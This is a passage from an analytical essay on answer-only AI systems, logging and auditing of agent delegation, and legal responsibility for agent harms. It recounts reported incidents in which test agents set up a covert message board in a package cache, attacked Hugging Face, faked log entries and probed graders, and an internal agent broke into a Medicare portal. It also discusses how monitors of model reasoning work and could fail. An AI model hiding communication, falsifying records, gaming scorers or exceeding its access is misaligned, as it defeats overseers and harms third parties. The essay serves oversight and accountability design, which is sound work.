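If the program compares timetables by delivery cost, it will favor timetables that benefit from any mistake in the cost calculation, such as the missing weight limit. The harm comes through the timetable, so better checks can catch it. But if the program scores reports by the savings expected once the team has read them, it is also comparing wordings, and a misleading report that gets a risky timetable adopted may score higher than an honest one. The sandbox wouldn't stop this, because the system gives the selected report to the team as its answer. The team should therefore have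 the system score the timetable itself and leave the reader's response out of the calculation.

The program may also contain an agent. It might train a small dispatcher that reassigns vans in a simulated network, or call a language model in a loop to try out strategies. While this stays in the sandbox, the agent's actions affect only the simulation. But if the answer is "run this dispatcher every morning", the question-answering system has delivered an agent, and the team that installs the dispatcher has given up the restriction. A rule that answers must be timetables and not programs would prevent this, but the team would lose a dispatcher that might have worked well.

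### When the answer alone changes the world

Yudkowsky's reply includes an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near, predicting that the patient will then give up and commit suicide. The suicide would get rid of the disease at no cost, and the system would have done nothing except answer.

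Delivery forecasts can have the same problem without any intent. Suppose a depot's managers hire as many vans as the system predicts they will use, and then use all of them. Forecasts of 10 and 14 vans would both come true and get the same accuracy score, although the second means paying for four extra vans. If the system chooses between them, it is choosing how many vans the depot hires.

The counterfactual design avoids this by forecasting what the managers would use if they never saw the answer, perhaps 11. That forecast may be wrong once they do see it. For example, a forecast of 40 late deliveries may lead the team to add a van and cut the number to five. The forecast is still useful if the team understands that it describes what would happen without the warning.

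Having a person approve the answer before the vans go out provides some protection, but it's hard to say how much. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he had not made much progress on describing precisely what human approval achieves. It achieves little if the person approves every timetable without checking. If software passes the answer straight to the drivers, the system has the same effects as an agent that sends out the vans itself.

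### Conditions for an answer-only system

A system can run code and still only answer questions if the harness enforces five conditions, each of which makes the system less useful.

| Condition | In the timetable job | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No outside effects | Sandbox without a network or credentials | No live traffic or prices, unless the team loads them first |
| Nothing kept between questions | The harness deletes the sandbox after each answer | The system repeats work and doesn't learn the team's preferences |
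| Fixed resources | Machines and limits set before the question | Hard questions may get poor answers, and reserved machines may sit idle |
| Repeatable runs | Same model version, data and random numbers | Slower computation, and no automatic model updates |
| Narrow output | A timetable in a fixed format | Little explanation and fewer unexpected solutions |

Banning the system from keeping results loses the savings from stored tables, but a library that the team approves and the system can only read recovers most of them. The resource limit should be a shared budget.

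Repeatability is a less familiar safety condition. If the same question always produces the same answer, an auditor can run it again, check that the recorded program produced the timetable, and change one input to see what difference it makes. The harness should stop searches after a set number of steps rather than after an hour, because a busy machine completes fewer steps in an hour and may return a different timetable. Graphics processors can also add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding slightly, so exact repetition may require slower settings. Repeatability doesn't show that the timetable is good, because a program can make the same mistakes every time.

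The limits on output also have to cover the system's explanation, because that is the part most able to mislead. A fixed program can instead report each van's route, hours and cost without persuasive wording. The team then loses the system's account of why it chose one region over another, which might have exposed an error.

Current research assistants have far more freedom than this. Anthropic's research system searches the live web and starts subagents, Claude Code keeps notes between sessions, and the sandbox in Codex covers only its own command tool. Suppliers allow this because customers want current information and work that continues from one session to the next.

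Epoch AI's benchmark of Erdős problems comes closer to an oracle, because the model works from an offline library on a limited budget and software checks its proof. The proof can be long, but a reader needs only the original statement and the checker's one-bit verdict, valid or invalid. However, the model still has lasting memory, which a strict oracle would have to erase between questions, and the pricing error meant the budget was not really fixed.

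### Could an oracle that meets the conditions be useful?

The best argument against such a system is that people want an oracle for questions they can't answer themselves, which tend to need recent information, long work that builds on earlier results, and a search that nobody could specify in advance. The conditions that keep the system from acting remove much of this. They also put the operator at a disadvantage, since a competitor who drops one of them gets better answers sooner. Yudkowsky observed that most software already runs without asking anybody. Cars adjust the fuel mix and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because the drawbacks of human approval would outweigh its benefits. People would also act on the oracle's answers, and better answers would lead to larger changes.

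The last point is true, but the conditions are meant only to close the other routes by which the system could affect the world, so that people or a checking program have one output to examine. Many valuable questions can be answered under these conditions. The delivery orders, road restrictions and prices can be in the sandbox before the system starts, and a program can check the timetable afterwards. Mathematical proofs suit the arrangement even better, because the statement and the library can stay fixed for months.

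Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) supports a broader version of this reply. Drexler argues that people can develop highly capable AI as a collection of services for particular tasks instead of a single agent with its own goals. The scheduler would be one service, another would load fresh traffic data each morning, and people would decide what to adopt. However, services can together form an agent if software connects them in a loop, so the team has to apply the conditions to the connections as well as to each service.

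A competitor might drop these conditions. Karnofsky considered a similar objection, that people would build agents to get ahead in a race for power. He thought this called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents but did not show that tools would fail. He is right about safety, but competitors would still have a commercial reason to drop the conditions. A scheduling firm will probably give up live traffic data only if a customer or regulator requires it, or if the data adds little.

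An answer-only system is unsuited to work that consists of interacting with the world. It can't negotiate with a depot, repair a live database or run a laboratory experiment from inside a sealed sandbox, and if it only proposed each step, a person would have to carry out hundreds of them. For these jobs the team needs an agent with limited permissions. The team can use an answer-only system for the timetable job if it loads the data first, accepts that the result may not account for the morning's roadworks, and checks every timetable before a van leaves.

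## Recording what was computed and by which agent

A team that lets its agent spend money, rent machines and start helpers may later have to find out what the agent and its helpers did. Suppose a customer learns that her address turned up on a machine rented for the timetable job. An investigator needs to know which agent uploaded it, with what program or command, what inputs that agent had, who authorised it to use the machine, and why it sent the address. A bad instruction from the first agent, a misleading web page and a decision to ignore a rule would each need a different fix.

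After a serious incident, METR also wants to know what safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What each route leaves out

The first agent's history answers few of these questions, because each way of offloading leaves part of the record somewhere else.

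| Route | What the first agent's history holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | The program and whatever it printed | Variables, intermediate files and the contents of any file it loaded |
| Stored results | The rows it looked up | Who computed them, when and from what |
| Rented machine | A job number and a results file | The machine's own logs, which may vanish at shutdown, and the provider's, which belong to the provider |
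| Subagent | The instructions and a short report | Every step in between, including the upload |
| Outside model or service | The question and the answer | The model version, its reasoning and any tools it used |

Code changes the record in the least obvious way. When a model compares timetables in its own text, the history contains each comparison. If the model writes a program to compare 10,000 timetables, the comparisons exist only as program state, and the history shows only the chosen timetable. The program may be a better explanation of the choice than prose, but only if the harness saved both the program and its data.

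### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best test so far of what an investigator can recover. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws, on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. But the agents all fetched software from one package repository, and some discovered that they could send messages by creating directories in its cache, because other agents could read the directory names. They sent longer files as hundreds or thousands of fragments.

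METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents on this message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95 per cent ran on an unreleased research model and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

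The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI first gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A check suggested these covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. OpenAI then searched for every transcript that mentioned the board. Using the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action behind them, and found a likely author for six more. Selecting transcripts by the channel the agents shared worked much better than selecting them by what looked suspicious.

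The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so METR estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Resets of the agents' working environments had also erased some activity, and some transcripts stopped early. The investigators think they had records of a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board.

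In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents made the log show one command while a different one ran. For example, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, though it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That seems to conflict with the false entries in transcripts OpenAI itself supplied, unless METR and OpenAI mean different logs.

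It was harder to trace who had authority to assign work than who had written a message. One agent, which no person had put in charge, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that led back to it. Agents also chose their own names, and on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action.

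Hugging Face, the victim, first noticed the attack through AI-assisted detection, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, recovered from logs on a code sandbox the attacker had used. But those logs did not show whose agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had seen the same account and an OpenAI hostname in its own investigation.

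Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read their reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. That belief had some basis, because OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. A log of actions without the task inputs would have hidden the most likely reason for the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions, so access to the reasoning did not produce agreement about motive.

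### Reading a model's written reasoning

Researchers call a model's written reasoning its "chain of thought". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that overseers should read it, and that for hard tasks it is part of the computation. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. Results from a late layer can reach the early layers again only through the tokens the model writes, so a long enough sequence of steps that each depend on the one before has to pass through the text. By default people can understand that text, because models learn from human writing.

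On easier tasks a model can reason without writing, but often writes anyway. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit a weaker basis for monitoring, since a model could drop it. They also list developments that could make reasoning harder to read even on difficult tasks:

- Training that rewards only correct outcomes may let the text drift away from ordinary language.
- Training the reasoning to look acceptable may make it a worse guide to how the model decided.
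- New designs may let models reason at length in internal numbers that nobody can read.

The argument about hard tasks depends on the model's text being its only working memory, but an agent with an interpreter can offload intermediate results to variables and files, which leaves a different kind of gap in the record. METR identified 5,855 files on the message board, mostly compressed archives. It decoded 4,489 of them and ran or inspected far fewer.

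*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes asking a general-purpose model to score reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer). For an agent that uses tools, the coverage score should also account for its programs and their results. Otherwise, an agent that does its hardest thinking in code will look opaque even when the code is easy to follow, or clear even when the important step is missing.

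The 2026 evidence on whether models' reasoning reveals misconduct is fairly encouraging. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated graders. Cheating had increased over the training runs behind the research model, and unauthorised messages between agents had become more serious. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts, but its search found none that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. One explanation it offers is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the models had little reason to expect a scorer to read them.

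But these reviewers knew what had happened and what to search for. OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning of every workload connected to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. It estimates, with hindsight, that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert on 27 June had already led responders to discover that ExploitGym agents were using the repository as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

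Korbak and colleagues warn that developers who repeatedly use monitoring to find and fix flaws in training may end up favouring models whose reasoning reveals less, which would make monitoring less effective. They recommend that developers regularly test how well their models can be monitored, publish the results when they release a model, and consider the scores when deciding whether to deploy it.

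### Building a record that survives

For the timetable job, the harness could keep a useful record in six steps.

1. Give every agent its own identifier and its own credentials. The harness attaches the identifier to each tool call, file, message and machine, along with the time. Before the attack, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one repository credential, so the credential alone could not show which agent had used it. OpenAI removed it from new workloads in early July.

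2. Link each agent to its parent and, through the chain, to the principal. The entry for the upload might read "team, first agent, subagent 7, machine 3". Dean and Larsen's proposed company logs contain similar pointers. A family tree of agents would have missed most of what mattered on the message board, though, because the agents there were strangers taking work from each other. The harness therefore has to log messages between agents as well.

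3. Sign each delegation. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The harness signs a statement of the task, the permissions, the budget and the expiry time, and the subagent presents it when it asks for a tool. The tool checks every link back to the principal's key, and refuses if any link grants more than the one before it.

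4. Save what a replay needs. This includes the programs, the input files, the random numbers, the model version and the results of outside calls. The replay should use the saved results, because a web page or a price may have changed. The model has to remain available too. METR could not put questions to the main model in the incident, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

5. Keep the log where no agent can write to it. Each entry should include a fingerprint of the previous one, a short code computed from its contents, so that a later edit or deletion shows. A separate monitor on the machine should record what actually ran. Comparing its record with the harness's log could expose a false command.

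6. Ask cloud providers to check who their customers are, and to record the agent's identifier with each rental. The team can then match its own log against the provider's.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried the third step themselves. Worried about impersonation, they began signing messages on 13 July, and METR counted 19 agents with public keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. Nothing linked an agent's first key to a person or a task, so a signature showed that the same agent was still writing, but not that it had authority to give orders. In at least one case an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. Software should therefore do the checking. OpenAI's published plan includes training agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels, but it does not describe signed delegation.

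Proposals for identity checks are older. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that companies renting out computing power for the most advanced AI should have to "know their customers", as banks do. Heim and other colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could also keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules.

Such checks suit very large training runs better than the timetable job, whose 80 processor-hours would attract little attention. They also identify the account holder, who may be a victim. In July the agents used other people's leaked credentials and ran code in a sandbox that another customer had rented from the cloud provider Modal, so a perfect identity check would have led investigators to that customer.

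### What the record costs

The 4.2 million tokens that the timetable job's 21 agents wrote come to about 15 megabytes, which costs little to store. Reading transcripts is much more expensive. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 of model time, or roughly $300 per transcript, because nobody could read so much unaided. AI agents did most of the reading and produced over a thousand pages of analysis, but one missed a large amount of data, another invented differences between two datasets, and a third failed to make clear that a proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. If every entry has an identifier and a time, investigators can establish who did what and when with a simple search, and use the expensive reading mainly to find out why.

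Rerunning the rented processors' whole search would cost another $478 at October prices. If the program saves its state every hour and repeats its steps exactly, an auditor can instead rerun one randomly chosen hour for about $48.

A complete log duplicates any sensitive data used in the job, so privacy limits what the team should record. For example, the team can keep customers' addresses in one encrypted file and put only a fingerprint of that file in the log. Fingerprints of individual addresses must be made using a secret key, or anyone could compute them for a list of known addresses and look for matches. The team should also set a date for deleting the file, though nobody will be able to replay the job exactly after that.

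Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, with some of the others paraphrased. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on showing reasoning to users. Users who saw it could spot problems, but companies might then train the reasoning to look safe, making it less useful to investigators. Giving independent investigators confidential access to the full record avoids some of the pressure to make the reasoning look safe, though the public then has to trust their account.

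## Assigning responsibility for delegated computation

Good records can show that subagent 7 rented a server and which program it ran there, but somebody still has to decide who pays for the damage. Suppose subagent 7 needs the journey time between every pair of 500 delivery addresses, in both directions, which is 500 × 499 = 249,500 figures. It rents a server for a few dollars and runs a program that requests them from a small company's online mapping service. The program immediately resends every failed request, so traffic grows as more requests fail. The service is down for six hours, until the server reaches its shut-off time, and the mapping company loses $40,000. Nobody on the team asked for these requests or knew about the server.

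### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who meets these conditions, because it describes what the machine will do and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Occasionally nobody is responsible, as when a remote-controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. We don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss through taxes or insurance.

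Matthias argues that machines that learn make such cases common. In his example, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery, so nobody could have predicted or prevented this failure. Better engineering won't remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody has enough control over the machine's action to take responsibility for it. He thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

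The argument is stronger for the particular event than for the decision to sell or use the machine. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lifts if it did not advertise the dangers properly, though he adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. The timetable team, by contrast, could have made its system safer by withholding the credentials that let agents rent servers.

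Later philosophers separate four gaps, and each needs a different remedy:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias was mainly concerned with this one.
- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved can't understand or explain their part in what happened.
- A public accountability gap exists when officials can't explain a decision to citizens.
- An active responsibility gap exists when people don't recognise or take up their duty to prevent harm in advance.

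Better records narrow both accountability gaps, and naming a person who must approve new servers narrows the gap in active responsibility. Neither measure would show that anyone deserves blame for the overload.

By 2023 Matthias was emphasizing power more than before. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

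### Many hands and the nearest human

The "problem of many hands", which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980, looks similar but has a different cause. It arises when so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s, since many people and companies build a typical piece of software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems become more complex.

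In Matthias's cases, the people involved have too little knowledge and control even together. In a many-hands case, they may have plenty between them, but no single person has enough. Sharing information or naming an owner can therefore solve a problem of many hands, but it can't create knowledge that nobody has. The overload is mostly a problem of many hands. The harness supplier knew that agents could rent servers, the subagent's program contained the faulty retry rule, and the cloud provider could measure the traffic.

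People sometimes blame one person too readily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a technical system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technical system. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. In the timetable job, the likely candidate is the employee who clicked "start", the last human to touch the job. That employee could not have found the retry rule beforehand, because the program containing it had not been written yet.

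### The case against a gap

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology does not create a responsibility gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can include new kinds of machine. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that using autonomous systems does not necessarily lead to a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

The best case for this view is that people can be responsible for harm without foreseeing the particular event. A dog's owner can't predict which visitor the dog will bite, and a manager can't predict a new employee's first mistake, yet we hold both responsible because they knew the kind of harm that might occur and could have reduced the risk. Unpredictability is therefore no excuse for someone who chose to put an unpredictable thing to work. Besides accepting blame, we expect responsible people to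 explain what happened, apologise, compensate the victim and change their practice, and they can do all of this without having foreseen the event. If nobody is at fault by this wider standard, we can treat the loss as an accident, as with the Mars vehicle, and share it across society.

Matthias can reply to the first step that everyone who uses a machine knows it might fail. If such general knowledge is enough, the knowledge condition excludes almost nobody. The dispute is therefore about how specific the foreseeable harm has to be.

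The sceptics are right about the overload. Flooding a website with retries is a familiar fault in programs, and a limit on requests per second prevents it, so somebody should have set one. Matthias's argument fits stranger behaviour better, such as OpenAI's agents using directory names as a message board before the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI had an alert about the board in June, so it had the knowledge that is missing in Matthias's cases. There may be nobody to blame for a new kind of harm, but there usually is once someone has seen the first example.

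### What delegation adds

In Matthias's cases, the machine becomes unpredictable because it learns after delivery. An agent with tools can be unpredictable without learning, because it chooses its programs and helpers while the job runs. Its manual can list the tools but not the programs that the agent will write with them.

Delegation also brings in companies that never agreed to work together. The team chose its harness supplier, but the agent chose the cloud provider and the mapping service. Neither company knew it was taking part in a scheduling job, and the team has no contract with the mapping company to determine who bears a loss.

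Instructions also lose content as they are passed down. The team asked for the cheapest timetable, the first agent asked subagent 7 for journey times in its region, and subagent 7 wrote a program to collect them. Each instruction was reasonable, and none included six hours of continuous requests. An employee given an equally vague order would at least have made a choice that we could ask about and judge, but no person ordered or chose the computation that caused this overload.

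One response is to treat the software as part of the person who uses it, as the extended mind thesis does with Otto's notebook. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, ask how this affects responsibility. Their "AI-extenders" are devices that do a substantial part of the user's thinking, such as the navigation app of a taxi driver who always follows it and could barely find her way without it. They adopt three conditions for being a moral agent: the capacity to choose freely, the capacity to deliberate about moral reasons, and the motivation and ability to act on that deliberation. A device can strengthen or weaken any of these. In one thought experiment, a woman whose disorder severely impairs her self-control wears a shirt that improves it, and can then make moral decisions that she could not make before.

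By the same reasoning, if a harness alerts the team whenever a subagent rents a server, the team gains knowledge and control, and with them more responsibility. Relying on an agent can also reduce a person's knowledge and control, and with them their responsibility. If an employee has followed the agent's timetables for years and can no longer judge one unaided, the employer that arranged the work this way is a better candidate for blame than the employee.

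Telakivi and colleagues limit the idea to devices that are not autonomous. They distinguish a person A extended by a device E, written A[E], from a collective agent A+E, in which two agents act together. The optimisation program fits A[E] because it only runs the search it receives. Subagent 7 chose its own steps, so it is closer to their example of an autonomous system, a delivery robot. The team therefore can't describe the overload simply as its own action. That doesn't clear the team of responsibility, since an employer often answers for what an employee does even though they are separate agents.

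### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

These ideas also apply to a 2026 case that involved far fewer companies. On 18 June, OpenAI had an internal model researching Australian medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. It got past the portal's access controls and retrieved public and non-public data.

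OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. However, Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among what the model retrieved. The government has not published its full review, so outsiders can't determine which account is correct.

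The delays caused as much anger as the intrusion:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
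| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and other national bodies have learned of the incident |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. The government then took nine days to tell its senior officials.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for both the access and the response, but called the breaches accidental. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying that "our response here was not good enough" and that it is better to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI promised immediate notification in future and a review of its agents' testing back to November 2025.

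OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Without an investigation, the police's explanation doesn't establish that no law was broken. Companies also had no duty to tell the government. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament notification was at their discretion and they would welcome a law requiring it.

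In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including a new offence of failure to prevent harm. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the offence would apply to a company that is responsible for developing a model that does harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone meant the model to break in. This avoids Matthias's difficulty because the offence punishes an omission that people did control. Edison points out that the government has not yet defined how much a company must have known. The planned reporting duty is also less definite than some headlines suggest, because the review's third recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), asks the government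 only to "consider" one. Albanese says the government will introduce legislation in 2027.

The Medicare case is weak evidence for a responsibility gap. OpenAI trained the model, ran it, set its task and kept its logs, so it had nearly all the control, and it knew by 12 August what had happened. Services Australia contributed by running a server that accepted commands from strangers and by not watching an inbox closely. There was no duty to report and pay, but a legislature can create one without first deciding who deserves blame.

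### What existing law provides

Contract law already covers part of the overload case. The consultancy Thoughtworks notes that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, "electronic agents" can form contracts without a person reviewing each step. The team therefore probably owes the cloud provider the few dollars for the rental, even though nobody on the team approved it. The Act doesn't give an agent unlimited authority, however, so the answer still depends on the facts.

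Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others, "apparent authority" can bind a principal, the person or company being represented. This authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and the principal's own conduct led to that belief. Thoughtworks suggests that an AI agent's title, email address and place in a company's workflow could all support such a belief.

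Under the other rule, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority from the principal, and is then answerable to the principal for what the subagent does. If a human broker hires an assistant who loses the client's money, the client can claim from the broker. The team can't claim from a software agent in the same way, because the agent has no money or legal standing, and under the *Restatement*, programs are instruments of the people who use them. The team therefore has to try to recover its losses from the companies that supplied the agent.

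In 2024, an American court held that the complaint in *Mobley v. Workday* plausibly alleged that a company whose software screens job applicants was acting as an agent of the employers who used it. Thoughtworks stresses that the ruling was about whether the case could proceed, and that the alleged agent was the company, not its AI. The case had produced no finding of liability by late September 2026.

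California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses the reply that Matthias gives to the lift's manufacturer. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The harness supplier could still argue that it had no reason to expect a subagent to flood a mapping service, which brings the knowledge condition back as a question of foreseeability.

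The European Union's revised product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects whether or not they were careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when a company refuses. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that appear after sale if they still control the product, for example through updates.

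Yet the directive would not help the mapping company. It covers compensation to individuals for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use professionally, and a company's lost revenue is none of these. The company would have to rely on ordinary national law, which usually means proving fault.

Thoughtworks recommends that every agent have a "designated principal", a real person who is accountable for it, and that subagents never have wider permissions than the agent that started them. The first publication from Australia's AI Safety Institute covers the risks of agents that interact across organisations, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

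### Five parties and one overloaded service

To divide the mapping company's $40,000 loss, we can ask what each party knew, controlled and gained.

| Party | Knew | Controlled | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That agents sometimes write faulty programs | Training and general safeguards | A fee for the tokens |
| Deployer, which supplies the harness | That its agents could start helpers and rent servers | Default limits, approvals and logs | A subscription |
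| User, the scheduling team | The task and the budget, but not the server | Credentials, permissions and whether to run the job | A cheaper timetable |
| Cloud provider | That one machine was sending unusual traffic, if it looked | The machine itself | A few dollars |
| Tool maker, which wrote the rental tool | That agents would call the tool, not people | Whether the tool demands a request limit and an owner | A small fee, or nothing |

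The developer had the most general knowledge but the least control over this job. It could train its models to add pauses between retries, and it would share the blame if it knew they routinely left them out. Otherwise, it is no more responsible than a school that taught a careless employee to program.

On these facts, the deployer has the largest share of responsibility because it built a product in which a subagent can rent a machine without anyone seeing it. It could also have limited outgoing requests for every customer at once. It knew more than any single customer about how its agents behave, because it could compare thousands of jobs.

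The team gained most from the job and supplied the credentials. It didn't need to understand retry rules to see that an agent able to rent servers might misuse one, and it could have turned off that ability. Not knowing about the server is a poor excuse, since the team had chosen a set-up that gave it no information.

The cloud provider rents out huge numbers of machines and can't examine what each is for, so its share of responsibility starts near zero, but it grows if the provider ignores a warning. If the mapping company had complained after two hours, the provider could have prevented the last four of the six hours, or about $27,000 of the loss if the loss built up evenly. The tool maker gained little, but it knew that software would call the tool and could have refused requests that didn't set a traffic limit.

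A fair division might assign $20,000 to the deployer, $16,000 to the team and $4,000 to the tool maker, though other reasonable people would choose different figures. A court might also reduce the mapping company's compensation if the company accepted unlimited requests from anonymous machines, but victims should not have to build defences against every careless agent.

### Three rules for who pays

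Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. An American judge, Learned Hand, suggested in 1947 that a precaution is required when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the team runs 250 scheduling jobs a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $40,000 outage. The expected loss is $40 a job, or $10,000 a year. If a request limit costs $500 a year and cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000, it prevents $9,000 of expected loss, so leaving it out was negligent.

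Negligence works badly for delegated computation, although it fits ordinary ideas of fairness. The deployer, the team and the tool maker could each have set the limit, and each can say it reasonably relied on the others. The mapping company would have to use their records to prove what each knew. Even if all three take reasonable care, the mapping company bears the remaining expected loss of $1,000 a year, though it gained nothing from the jobs.

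Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, so Matthias's conditions no longer matter for compensation. It also makes the payer consider how often to run risky jobs, not just how carefully. A team that must pay the remaining $4 of expected harm per job will skip jobs worth less than $4 to it.

Deciding who should pay is difficult. If developers paid for every harm, they would raise prices for all customers, and careful teams would subsidise careless ones. If cloud providers paid, they would have to inspect their customers' work, which raises the same privacy problems as inference monitoring. A victim who could claim the full amount from any of the five would be well protected, but might pursue the richest company instead of the one best able to prevent the next outage.

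Under a rule that the principal answers for the whole tree, whoever started the job would be strictly liable to outsiders for harm done by any agent, program or machine below them, at any depth. The mapping company would only need to trace the server to the team, not work out which agent did what. The team could not reduce its liability by adding another level of helpers, just as it can't enlarge a shared budget that way. If the deployer's or tool maker's products were faulty, the team would then recover money from them under contracts that it can negotiate in advance.

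This rule could make the team a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures it had little control over. Small customers can rarely negotiate with large suppliers, and a supplier may write its contract so that the customer bears all the liability. The law should therefore limit such clauses when the fault lies in the supplier's product. The rule should also apply to the organisation that ran the job, not the employee who started it, because the organisation chose the tools and kept the savings.

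The tree can also have the wrong root or more than one. If a thief runs the job with the team's stolen key, the thief is the true root, and the team should be liable only for careless handling of the key. If subagent 7 takes an assignment from another company's agent, two principals may have contributed to one harm. The victim should then be able to recover the full amount from either principal, and the principals should divide it between themselves, because they have the logs and the victim doesn't.

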